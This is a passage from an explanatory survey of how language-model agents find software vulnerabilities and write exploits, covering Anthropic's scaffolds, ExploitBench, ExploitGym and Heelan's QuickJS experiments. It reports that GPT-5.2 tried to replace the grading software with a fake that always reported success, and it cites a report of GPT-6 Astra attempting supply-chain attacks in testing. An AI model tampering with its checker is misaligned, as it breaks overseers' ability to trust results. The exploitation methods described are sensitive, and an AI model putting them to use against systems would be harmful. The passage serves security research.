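- In Online Arena, the agent has no fixed target. It sees which code remains unexplored, chooses what to pursue and looks for bugs on the way. This tests its ability to explore.

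The first two modes share 60 tasks. Shi and colleagues tested 15 configurations, pairing seven models from DeepSeek, Z.AI, Moonshot AI and Alibaba's Qwen team with various scaffolds. The fairest comparison covers all seven models in the same scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Code.

| Model, in Claude Code | Solved without feedback, of 60 | Solved with feedback, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 30 | 33 |
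| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 25 |
| Kimi-K3 | 15 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 21 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 5 | 21 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 9 | 18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1 | 14 |
| Average | 19.3% | 36.4% |

Qwen3.8-Max scored 55.0% with feedback, the best result of all 15 configurations, but it solved only three more tasks than it did without feedback. Models that solved few tasks by reading alone gained the most, so feedback may partly make up for weaker understanding. But each model tried each task only once in each mode, so a difference of three tasks could easily be chance. The paper does not test models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

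Feedback helped at both stages. The share of attempts that reached the right function rose from 62.6% to 75.2%. Of those, the share that also took the right branch rose from 30.8% to 48.4%. Without feedback, some agents stopped after a near miss because they could not tell that they had missed.

An agent also has to be able to use the feedback. In Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold, feedback made almost no difference to three of the five models tested, and none of those three solved more than 4% of the tasks with or without it. The choice of scaffold changed Kimi-K2.6's result more than feedback did. With feedback, the model solved 35.0% of the tasks in Claude Code, 16.7% in its maker's own scaffold and 3.7% in Terminus 2.

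### Exploring after a fuzzer has levelled off

Online Arena is more directly relevant to plateaus. Shi and colleagues ran a fuzzer on 11 programs for 72 hours, by which time its coverage had typically flattened. They then had agents start from the fuzzer's collected inputs, with five models working on each program for 12 hours. On average, the models closed 25% to 31% of the gap between the fuzzer's coverage and complete coverage.

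The researchers also confirmed 18 bug finds by individual models, which came to 13 distinct bugs in six programs once they had merged the duplicates. The preview version of Qwen3.8-Max found seven. Qwen3.7-Max found none, although it had closed a quarter of the coverage gap. Half of the 18 finds were in QuickJS, a small engine for running JavaScript. The agents found no bugs in OpenSSL, PHP or three other programs.

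The 13 bugs include hangs, memory leaks and incorrect behaviour as well as crashes, so some may not be vulnerabilities. Shi and colleagues compare the models only with each other, not with a fuzzer left running for another 12 hours. The fuzzer's coverage had become so flat that the extra time would probably have added little, but without that comparison, the number of the 13 bugs it would have found is unknown.

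### Do the models search or reason?

Repetition gives a model more chances to notice a bug, and feedback lets it correct an attempt that was nearly right. Neither benefit proves that a model searches. The discovery curve depends only on how often runs succeed, so a model that guesses correctly in 8% of runs produces the same curve as one that reasons correctly in 8% of runs. A benefit from feedback doesn't prove that a model reasons either, because coverage-guided fuzzers also depend on feedback.

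The number of attempts is more informative. Qwen3.8-Max solved half of the SWE-Test tasks without any feedback, which would be very hard by blind guessing. Where Shi and colleagues counted uses of the feedback tool, the median ranged from 4 to 25.5 per task, far fewer tries than a fuzzer can make in a second. More attempts did not consistently help. Kimi-K2.6 used the tool about six times as often in Terminus 2 as in its maker's scaffold and solved fewer tasks, though Qwen3.7-Max did better in the scaffold where it used the tool more.

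The researchers also varied how much GLM-5.1 reasoned before answering. Without feedback on failed attempts, it solved 4 of the 60 tasks at the low setting, 2 at medium and 11 at high. The drop at medium may be due to chance, but the high setting brought a clear improvement even without feedback, which fits the reasoning claim better than the search claim.

The reasoning is unreliable, however, which is why repetition helps. Heelan first proposed fixing his bug by clearing the reference to the user's record after releasing the record. The new bug showed him that this was not enough, because a second connection could still use the record between those two steps. He went back to o3's reports on the original bug and found that some contained the same mistake, while others correctly described the fix as inadequate.

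## Reading source code for flaws: Anthropic's file-by-file searches

Anthropic's red team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, spreads its runs across the code, since repeating the same request gives a model more chances to notice the same bugs. Thomas Ptacek describes the method in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, which he wrote after talking to Nicholas Carlini, a member of the team. Carlini wrote a short script that went through every source file in a project and started a new run of Claude Opus 4.6 on each. The script asked every run to find an exploitable vulnerability, starting with that file, and write a report. Carlini then gave each report to a fresh run and asked it to verify the bug. Ptacek thinks anyone could write these scripts in 15 minutes.

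Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a fuller version. They used it in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers. It works as follows:

1. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container, a closed environment without internet access.
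2. Claude ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet or checks logins might get a 5.
3. A separate agent starts on each file, with the highest-ranked files first. It reads the code, guesses where a bug might be, runs the program to test the guess, and repeats this as often as it needs to.
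4. The agent either reports that there is no bug or submits a report with a demonstration.
5. A final agent judges whether the reported bug is real and important. This removes bugs that would affect hardly anyone.

The runs are independent, but within each run the agent iterates with feedback. Carlini and colleagues start the runs from different files so that the agents don't find the same bug hundreds of times. In terms of the discovery curve, a new starting file changes the chance of finding each bug. Ptacek compares the runs to pulls on a slot machine and says the starting file keeps the model from returning to the same obvious ideas.

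### How Anthropic checked 500 bugs

In the first project, which Anthropic reported in February 2026, the team gave Opus 4.6 no instructions on how to use its debuggers and fuzzers. It focused on memory-safety bugs because they can be checked reliably. Either the program crashes, or the tool AddressSanitizer detects that it has accessed memory it shouldn't. Claude then critiqued the resulting crashes, merged duplicates and ranked the rest. Anthropic's researchers validated the first bugs and wrote patches by hand, and the company brought in outside specialists as the number of bugs grew.

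The total of more than 500 therefore includes only bugs that a person has confirmed. But Anthropic did not publish the number of runs, their cost or the number of candidates that failed the checks, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. Ptacek puts the success rate of Carlini's two scripts at "almost 100%". He presumably means the reports that pass the second script, since most files in a well-tested project contain no exploitable bug, but he does not say what share of reports that script rejects.

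A model's review of a reported bug is less useful when no crash can confirm the bug. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes an automated bug hunter that Joseph Thacker and a partner built over five months. About 80% of its raw findings were false positives. They added an agent solely to disprove findings, which lowered the rate to about 60%. Many of their best finds were access-control flaws, which let one user reach another user's data while the website keeps running normally. This project and Anthropic's used different systems on different targets, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the crash test is a large part of why Anthropic's results had few false positives.

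### Three finds, three methods

Anthropic described three of the bugs in detail, and Claude took a different route to each.

The first was in Ghostscript, which processes PostScript and PDF files. Claude tried a fuzzer and then read through the code, but found nothing significant. It then read the project's change history and noticed an earlier security fix. It looked for other places that called the same function, found one that the fix had not covered, and built a file that crashed the program.

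Claude's work on OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, also began with failed attempts at fuzzing and reading the code. Claude then searched for functions that programmers often misuse and found several calls to `strcat` in a row, a known dangerous pattern. This function adds one piece of text to the end of another without checking that the result fits in the memory set aside for it. Here the text could overflow, much like the caption in the picture viewer. Existing fuzzers had rarely run that line because an input has to satisfy many conditions to reach it.

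In CGIF, a library for GIF images, Claude had to understand a compression algorithm. The library assumed that compressed data is never larger than the original. GIF files use an algorithm called LZW, which builds a table of sequences it has already seen and writes a short code whenever one of them recurs. The table has a fixed size, and when it fills up, LZW writes an extra code to clear it. An image that fills the table can therefore become larger when compressed and overflow the memory reserved for it. Anthropic points out that tests could run every line of CGIF and take every branch without exposing the bug, because it depends on a specific sequence of operations. The team was more surprised by how Claude proved the bug than by how it found it. The example is therefore best used as evidence that Claude understood the algorithm when it built an input to trigger the bug.

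Joe (2026) provides some outside confirmation. Two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, he posted a list on the Openwall security site of public code changes that appear to fix all three bugs. The CGIF fix was already in a release, but the Ghostscript fix was not.

### Ptacek's case for the models

Ptacek found and exploited vulnerabilities professionally for 15 years, and he thinks nobody could design a better problem for an agent than this work. One reason he gives is that before a model reads any of the target's code, it already encodes a detailed picture of how large open-source programs fit together, along with every documented class of bug. People had to learn this bit by bit. Ptacek recalls exploit developers who learned the memory layout of font software in detail only because it helped them break into browsers.

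Once researchers find a suspicious piece of code, they have to work out whether an attacker's input can reach it and what the input must contain to do harm there. In the picture viewer, a single file needs a valid header, a caption length above 64 and a matching checksum. Ptacek sees bug finding as a combination of matching known bug classes and solving constraints like these, and he considers models exceptionally good at both. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so an agent can test its own attempts, and it will keep trying for as long as someone pays to run it.

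He concludes from this that attackers no longer need to choose their targets carefully if expert attention now costs almost nothing. When that attention was scarce, experts focused on browsers and phones, where a working exploit was most valuable, and gave much less of it to routers, printers and the systems of regional banks and hospitals.

Ptacek had expected agents to need elaborate analysis tools and was impressed that Carlini's scripts did without them. He connects this to Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argued that in AI research, more data and computing power have beaten methods built on human expertise. The scripts also found a serious flaw in the publishing system Ghost that lets an attacker insert commands into database queries, so the method is not limited to memory-safety bugs.

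Some of the experts Ptacek consulted disagreed with parts of this. A friend at a large vendor expects agents to depend heavily on program-analysis tools, and thinks layered defences will keep exploits difficult even when bugs are easy to find. Another researcher, whom Ptacek calls the smartest he knows, agrees that agents will produce working zero-days in practically everything. But he or she regards the results as variations on well-documented themes, and says many techniques are not documented at all. Ptacek accepts that this leaves room for people at the top of the field. He adds that the finds with the greatest impact in his own career tended to be boring.

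A Hacker News reply, apparently also by Ptacek, contrasts the models with fuzzers. According to the reply, a fuzzer can detect a crash but not whether it has found a vulnerability, and most crashes are not exploitable. The reply compares the models' method to static analysis, which examines code without running it. Carlini's agents do identify possible flaws this way, but they also run the program to test them. Ptacek's overall case also relies on both reasoning and search, since solving constraints is reasoning and his slot machine describes search.

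### Are the models only rescanning for old mistakes?

In the Hacker News discussion of *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, the commenter m132 was more sceptical about Anthropic's three examples. m132 argued that in all three, the model's analysis of the code failed, and it then fell back on patterns from the change history or on common programming mistakes. In m132's view, Anthropic had automated the familiar corporate routine of searching a whole codebase for problems that people already understood.

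This description fits Ghostscript and OpenSC but not CGIF, so the "all" is wrong. Even in those two cases, the pattern only narrowed down where to look. Many calls to `strcat` are harmless, so Claude still had to recognise that this one wasn't, and in Ghostscript it had to build a file that demonstrated the flaw. It had also tried a fuzzer on both programs without success.

The examples don't show how common each route was. Anthropic chose these three bugs from more than 500 because it thought they showed the advantages of language models. If most of the others were left over from old fixes, the method should level off fairly soon, because a project has only so many past fixes to compare against, a limit that doesn't apply to finds like the one in CGIF.

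### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

The Mythos Preview report includes costs, which the first report lacked. Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which cost just under $20,000 in total. The worst bug they found was 27 years old and let an attacker crash the machine over a network, and the runs produced several dozen other findings. On FFmpeg, a widely used library for video and images, several hundred runs cost about $10,000 and uncovered a 16-year-old bug and several others.

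The run that found the old OpenBSD bug cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Someone who wanted only that bug would have had to pay for most of the search. The search cost an average of a few hundred dollars per finding, and some of those findings may be minor.

The OpenBSD bug is hard to describe as a match with an old pattern. When OpenBSD sends data, it keeps a list of gaps in what the receiving computer has confirmed. As confirmations arrive, it deletes gaps from the list and sometimes adds a new one at the end. Because a check is missing, the receiving computer can confirm a range that begins at an impossible position, which is normally harmless. But OpenBSD stores positions as numbers that wrap around, like an old car's odometer, so an impossible position can count as both before the gap and after the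 newest confirmed data. Someone who considered each condition separately would conclude that they could not both be true. When both are true, OpenBSD deletes the only gap on the list, tries to attach a new one to it, and crashes.

The FFmpeg bug also depends on a condition that ordinary data never meets. FFmpeg numbers the slices that make up a video frame, and its table uses 65,535 to mark positions that belong to no slice. Nothing prevents a frame from having enough slices to reach that number. If one does, FFmpeg treats an empty position as part of the picture and writes outside the memory it should use. Real videos have a handful of slices per frame, so a fuzzer that makes random changes to them is very unlikely to produce such a frame. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the bug critical and expect it would be difficult to exploit.

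Both bugs support the reasoning claim, since a model could hardly have found them by blind guessing. But the projects that found them were still searches, in which hundreds of runs found something else or nothing. Carlini and colleagues report totals but not when each bug was found, so readers cannot tell from their figures whether the last hundred runs on OpenBSD were less productive than the first hundred.

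Anthropic's regular tests of its models provide evidence on whether finds level off from one model to the next. Each model runs once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and Anthropic grades the worst crash each run can cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels. Mythos Preview caused 595 at those levels, and ten of its runs reached the highest level, complete control over what the program does next. The older models never reached that level. Every model had one run per entry point, so extra repetition cannot explain the improvement.

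### How much of this can outsiders verify?

By April, Anthropic was claiming thousands more high-severity and critical vulnerabilities. This number is less certain than the 500, because people had not yet checked most of them. Professional contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, and to within one level in 98%. Anthropic's projection of more than a thousand critical bugs assumes that the remaining reports are equally reliable, but they may not be, because the team sends the most severe bugs for review first.

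Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the bugs, so Anthropic withheld the details of nearly all of them. For some, it published a hash, or fingerprint, of the document that describes the bug or the exploit. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the company already had that exact text in April. This prevents Anthropic from inventing a bug and backdating it, but it doesn't let outsiders verify the total number of bugs.

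For memory-safety bugs, the oracle gives some assurance that the findings are real. Carlini and colleagues had not encountered a false positive in FFmpeg, and Mozilla confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs that Anthropic had reported using Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview also finds many logic bugs, including ways to bypass a login, but they have no near-perfect check for these.

### A flaw in what the code trusts

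In May 2026 Google's threat intelligence group reported what it believed was the first zero-day exploit that criminals had built with AI, according to ITPro's *Google says AI is now being used to build zero-days*. The exploit relied on a logic bug, and the attackers planned to use it on a large scale. Google thinks it may have stopped them by discovering the exploit first.

The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid username and password bypass two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. The flaw came from an assumption about trust that a developer had written into the code. A hypothetical program might skip the second check for any request labelled as internal, because its developer assumed that outsiders could not add the label. The program would not crash if an outsider added it, but a reader who understands the purpose of the second check could notice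 that the exception defeats it.

Google argues that language models have an advantage here. Fuzzers and conventional code scanners look for crashes and dangerous function calls, while a model can infer what the developer intended and spot the contradiction. Google also says that models still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large business systems.

The evidence that AI found the flaw is weaker than the evidence that AI helped write the exploit. The script had long explanatory comments, a tidy textbook style and an invented severity score, which explain Google's "high confidence" that the criminals used a model (not its own Gemini, it believes). But a person could have noticed the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. Google's report also describes a group known as APT45, which sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits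 for them.

### Small models and the right function

When a model finds a bug after being pointed at the right file, much of the credit may belong to the choice of file. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, the scanning company behind the repetition studies, made this argument soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that AISLE took the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models that anyone can download. These models reproduced much of Mythos Preview's analysis. Fort concludes that the advantage lies in the system around the model and the security expertise built into that system.

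The test leaves out the hardest part of the job. In a discussion that evelinag (2026) started about Fort's article, one commenter quotes AISLE's caveat that the models received the vulnerable function directly, "often with contextual hints". One of these hints was to consider wraparound, which is the key to the OpenBSD bug. Another commenter defends the test by arguing that a good scaffold would produce such hints itself. That is partly true of Anthropic's method, which also directs an agent to each file, but each agent starts with a whole file and no clue about what is wrong with it.

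The small models also produced too many false positives. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* notes that they flagged the vulnerable code in 18 cases out of 18, but also flagged safe code in 12 out of 18. In a project with 1,000 functions, five of them vulnerable, a model with those rates would flag all five and about 663 of the 995 safe ones, so fewer than one report in a hundred would be real. A model that can recognise vulnerable code is therefore useful for a search only if it also rarely flags safe code, or if an oracle can sort its reports with little effort.

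AISLE followed up with a scanner that searches files by itself, and tested it on a 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-OSS-20B, each detected the flaw in two of three trials. When clearbluejar ran the unmodified scanner over a whole subsystem of FreeBSD, it appeared to miss the flaw with both models. AISLE had not stated how much code each model had to search, so the results may not conflict, but they suggest that a small model's success depends on how narrowly someone has chosen the code it searches.

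Fort separates these tests from AISLE's real work, calling them "toy experiments with tiny models" in a reply to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay that criticises the comparison. He points instead to the zero-days that AISLE has found in heavily tested software. In *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he claims that AISLE's system, using widely available models, matches Mythos Preview at finding such bugs. The projects' maintainers have confirmed the bugs, so this is better evidence than the snippets. But it comes from a company with a product to sell, and lists of confirmed bugs don't show how much searching or human help each system needed.

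### When coverage beats a cleverer agent

A comparison from July 2026 tests coverage more directly. Eddie Zhang tried several tools on phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses, in which he knew of an unpublished flaw that let a logged-in user make the program load a file it shouldn't. No public description existed at the time, so the models could not have remembered the answer from training. PentesterLab summarises the results:

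| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| Semgrep, a conventional code scanner | Missed the flaw |
| Strix, an autonomous agent | Missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens |
| Frontier models | Found it on some attempts |
| Local model with a simple file-by-file scaffold | Found it every time, using 120 million tokens |

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and token counts measure how much a model has read and written. Almost every model recognised the flaw once the review reached the right file. Strix chose where to look and never reached the flaw, whereas the simple scaffold went through the whole repository.

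The simple scaffold also used twice as many tokens as Strix, so the comparison was not on equal budgets. PentesterLab's main point is that the extra tokens cost little more than electricity on a local machine, which makes it affordable to read all the code. The test covered only one flaw, which the tester already knew about, so it is weak support for a general rule. However, the same scaffold later found a previously unknown flaw in another program, myVesta, within eight hours.

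This helps explain why Anthropic's simple loop works so well. An agent given a whole project must decide what to read and may stop before it reaches the bug. A script that lists the files removes that decision, though the loop may find fewer new bugs once it has covered every file.

### Can many weak agents replace a strong one?

If coverage matters this much, a group of weak models might match a strong one. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea on a C program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine vulnerabilities. Seven agents with different roles worked through three rounds and shared their findings. The agents used a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop.

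The full system found all nine bugs in about four minutes. Besides the agents, it included rules that searched for suspicious text patterns, hand-made test inputs, and AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors. The researchers then removed the rules, the hand-made inputs, and a step that tidied up the agents' labels, and ran the same model on the same program. This time the agents triggered none of the bugs. They pointed to two of the nine vulnerable lines and correctly named the type of flaw in one.

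The agents therefore contributed very little to the perfect score. Pattern rules and prepared inputs accounted for seven of the nine bugs, and another part of the system had already found the only bug credited to the model's reading of the code. The researchers had also adjusted the system to these nine bugs over five versions. They rely on the difference between the two set-ups and don't treat the nine out of nine as a measure of ability. The experiment shows that a scaffold can produce almost all of a result that is credited to the model. It does not show that a stronger model would need the same help, because the researchers never varied the model.

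There are signs that newer models need less scaffolding. Three weeks after its account of phpIPAM, PentesterLab described how the company Winfunc found six vulnerabilities in the web server NGINX with the models GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2. Earlier versions of Winfunc's scaffold had needed detailed instructions on what to look for, and PentesterLab concluded that the scaffold seemed to matter much less than it had a few months before. According to the interview with Carlini on Security Cryptography Whatever that preceded Ptacek's essay, finding a crash once required an elaborate scaffold, but a short request to a coding agent was now more or less enough, though a person still had a lot of work to do. By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had cut its instructions to a single paragraph but kept the list of files and the final check.

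## Turning a known bug into an exploit: QuickJS and Chrome

Most of the searches described so far end with a bug report and, at best, a file that crashes the program. An attacker still has to turn the bug into an exploit. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, tested this step alone. He built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked them to write working exploits for a single bug against increasingly strong defences.

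The bug was in QuickJS, a small engine for JavaScript (the programming language of web pages) that also appeared in SWE-Test. Like the ksmbd bug in Heelan's o3 experiment, it was a use-after-free. Another of his agents had found it, and it was a zero-day, so there was no public exploit to copy. Each agent received a report on the bug and a script that triggered it. Heelan's instructions explained the task and the tools but gave no advice on writing exploits or getting past a defence. He usually ran ten agents per model in each scenario. Each agent could use up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

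The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six, and Opus 4.5 solved four. In his technical write-up, *Anamnesis*, Heelan explains that he never ran Opus 4.5 on the hardest scenario because it had struggled with similar tasks. In the other scenario it didn't solve, all ten of its runs failed. He considers ten runs too few to rank the models. He published his prompts, tools and raw results. In *AI and Security*, the German news site heise online contrasted this openness with reports that readers have to take on trust.

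### One defence after another

Two defences from the picture-viewer example, Data Execution Prevention and address space layout randomization, applied throughout. Heelan then added others:

- He made a table of function addresses, a common target for attackers, read-only.
- He added a check that stops the program from jumping to the wrong kind of function.
- He turned on a processor feature that keeps a protected record of where each function should return to.
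- He put QuickJS in a sandbox that stops it from starting other programs, and removed its own functions for opening files.

The agents first turned the bug into a reliable way to read and change QuickJS's memory. They then needed to find something in that memory that they could change to gain control, and each new defence ruled out some of the earlier choices. The agents used known gaps in the defences, such as a check that covers QuickJS but not the system library it relies on, and did not find a general way to break any of them. Heelan points out that human exploit developers use the same gaps and rarely invent new ways around a defence.

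In the hardest scenario, which had all of these defences, the agent had to write a given text to a file. GPT-5.2 did this by chaining seven calls to functions already in memory. Heelan had not seen the approach before and could not find it described online, though he suspects that some professionals know it. The successful run took just over three hours, used about 50 million tokens and cost about $50. Heelan was running four agents in parallel, so the total cost was closer to $150. He had also doubled the token limit for this scenario, and the same run would have counted as a failure under the usual limit of 30 million.

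### Two conditions for industrialised hacking

Heelan calls a task "industrialised" when an organisation's capacity to do it depends on how many tokens it can spend rather than how many hackers it employs. He says this requires an agent that can search the space of possible solutions without human help, and a fast, accurate and automatic check of success. The agent needs suitable tools, a place to experiment, and a model that can interpret what happens and decide sensibly what to try next. Exploit development met both conditions in his tests. As the scenarios got harder, he could keep finding solutions by spending more, and he reached the limit of his budget before that of the models.

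The second condition is easier to meet for exploits than for bugs. An exploit lets someone do something the program should prevent, so you can check for one by trying to do that thing. In Heelan's set-up, QuickJS could not open network connections, so in one scenario his checker waited for a connection that could arrive only if the exploit had worked. He could write this test before any agent started, and it applied whichever route the agent took.

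No equivalent test exists for "find a vulnerability". A crash will confirm the picture viewer's caption bug, but confirming the album bug requires someone to write a rule about passwords for that particular program. An agent also knows it has finished once its exploit works, whereas no automatic check can show that a program has no bugs left. Heelan nevertheless thinks that using more tokens already produces more discoveries. He cites OpenAI's Aardvark project, which reported finding more and better bugs as it used more tokens.

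Even a good check needs protection from tampering by the agent. One scenario required exploits that did not depend on fixed positions in memory. Heelan had no simple test for this, so his checker used Opus 4.5 to read the exploit and judge whether it met the requirement. In one run, GPT-5.2 tried to replace the software that sent the request to Opus with a fake version that always reported success.

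Heelan adds that it helps if an agent can search entirely offline. An exploit developer can fail a thousand times on a private copy of QuickJS without anyone noticing, while an intruder inside a company's network may be caught after one wrong move. Heelan therefore thinks his results reveal less about network intrusions. Pwn2Own fits the offline pattern well because contestants build and test their exploits at home.

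### From QuickJS to Chrome's V8

QuickJS has about 74,000 lines of code. Heelan estimated that the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox were about ten times larger and at least ten times more complex. He expected that models could write exploits for those too, either already or soon, but said nobody could be sure without using the tokens to test it.

Four months later, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, using 41 bugs that Google had already fixed. The agent received the vulnerable source code, a description of the bug, the patch, and debugging tools. It had 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. V8's own sandbox, which confines a web page's objects to one area of memory, stayed on.

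ExploitBench does not simply record success or failure. It checks for 16 separate capabilities, grouped into five tiers that an exploit developer would normally climb in order:

1. Run the code that the patch changed.
2. Trigger the bug, so that the vulnerable version behaves differently from the fixed one.
3. Gain control over memory inside V8's sandbox.
4. Read or change memory outside the sandbox, or learn where things are located there.
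5. Take over what the processor does next and run code of the attacker's choice.

An automatic checker tests the higher tiers with random values and repeats each test with three different memory layouts. Agents submitted 429 attempts that contained a fixed memory address, which might have worked once by luck, but none earned credit for it.

Each model had three runs per bug. For each stage, the table shows how many of the 41 bugs had at least one run that reached it without reminders from the scaffold.

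| Model | Triggered the bug | Control inside the sandbox | Access outside it | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

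Most of the models could trigger many of the bugs, but only Mythos Preview regularly escaped the sandbox. A benchmark that counted only crashes would have scored Mythos Preview at 37 and Opus 4.7 at 24, hiding most of the difference between them.

Some of these bugs have public write-ups, so a model may have seen an exploit during training. Lee and Brumley saw agents recall general techniques rather than whole exploits, though they can't rule out memorisation in every case. One exploit is good evidence against memorisation. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that the public exploits for the same bug worked only some of the time. Lee and the person who wrote one of those exploits had privately discussed a more reliable plan but dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that plan, although nobody had published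 it.

### Were the nudges human help?

Press reports gave Mythos Preview slightly higher figures. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*, Mythos Preview averages 9.90 of the 16 capabilities and reaches the top tier on 21 bugs, while GPT-5.5 averages 5.51 and reaches it on two. The magazine adds that Mythos Preview had "occasional human hints", and The Decoder, an AI news site, repeated this.

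The nudges are automatic messages from the scaffold, and Lee and Brumley state on the benchmark's website that they involve no human. Hints from people would have meant that the exploits were not the model's own work. An agent that has gone 50 turns without submitting anything gets an instruction to submit what it has. After three-quarters of the turns, the agent gets advice to consolidate its progress, and if it stops early, it gets a request to continue. None of these messages contains information about the bug.

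The nudges also did little for Mythos Preview. Its average without them was 9.55, and it ran its own code on 18 bugs without nudges and 16 with them. The figure of 21 combines both sets of runs, as Cheng and colleagues explain, so it comes from six runs per bug, not three. The model succeeded on 13 of the 21 bugs in both sets. GPT-5.5's two successes came only in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and one of them also needed nudges.

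The effect on other models was larger and went in both directions. With nudges in the benchmark's own scaffold, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 bugs, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures ended more of its runs early.

The claim of autonomy therefore holds only during a run. People had already chosen the bug, supplied the patch, built the test versions of V8, and written a checker that shows the agent which of the 16 capabilities it has achieved. An attacker would have to do some of that work or give it to another agent. Reaching the top tier is also only part of an attack on Chrome. Cheng and colleagues compare it to taking control of one browser tab. Brumley told Infosecurity Magazine that the results might not carry over to web applications.

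Accounts of who ran the tests differ. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits for using its models but was not involved in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and sent the results to the benchmark's creators, who verified them.

### Out of turns or out of ideas?

Lee and Brumley argue that the weaker models failed to escape the sandbox because of limited reasoning, not a limited budget. Their best evidence is that failed runs stopped with widely varying numbers of turns left. If the models had been short of turns, most of these runs should have ended at the 300-turn limit. The nudges also support this, because when the scaffold pressed GPT-5.5 to continue, it got further inside the sandbox on many more bugs but escaped on only one, compared with two without nudges.

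They also say that each further capability takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last. This is weaker evidence, because we would expect the number of turns to rise steeply if budget were the problem. The tenfold figure also doesn't match their account of Mythos Preview's successful runs, which typically had control inside the sandbox by turn 60 and a complete exploit between turns 110 and 200.

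Budget probably did matter for the strongest model in a second benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). *ExploitGym* gave agents 898 known bugs from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, with a two-hour limit for each and the main defences turned off. The team included researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the bugs and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, although GPT-5.5 exploited more of the Linux kernel bugs (22, against 12 for Mythos Preview). Success rates fell substantially when the researchers turned the defences on, but not to zero.

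Based on the average times Wang and colleagues report, Mythos Preview's failed attempts lasted about 112 of the 120 minutes allowed. Many must have run out of time, so a longer test might have produced more exploits. GPT-5.5's failures averaged only about 73 minutes, which suggests that it often gave up or submitted something wrong.

ExploitGym's automatic check counted an exploit as successful if the agent retrieved a secret value. Mythos Preview passed this check on 226 tasks, but on 69 of them it had not used the intended bug. An attacker can use any route that works, but a benchmark meant to measure exploitation of a particular bug needs a second check, for which Wang and colleagues used another agent.

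### Later models

The gap at V8's sandbox closed quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI states in *GPT-6 Astra* that it ran the test without the safeguards that restrict the public version. The security company Socket notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the score pools five attempts per bug. It is therefore not comparable with Mythos Preview's 9.90, which is an average over separate runs.

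OpenAI also warned that the model's earlier exposure to these old bugs may have inflated the score. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an outside review of the release, Astra scored only 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with bugs from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Memorisation could explain part of the drop, but the recent bugs may also be harder to exploit.

A perfect score also means that ExploitBench can no longer measure improvement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had made the same point about older security benchmarks, where scores were so close to the maximum that they did not show Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5. Such scores would level off over time because of the test, even if models kept improving. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on a harder test, where scores are still well below the maximum. Astra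 solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

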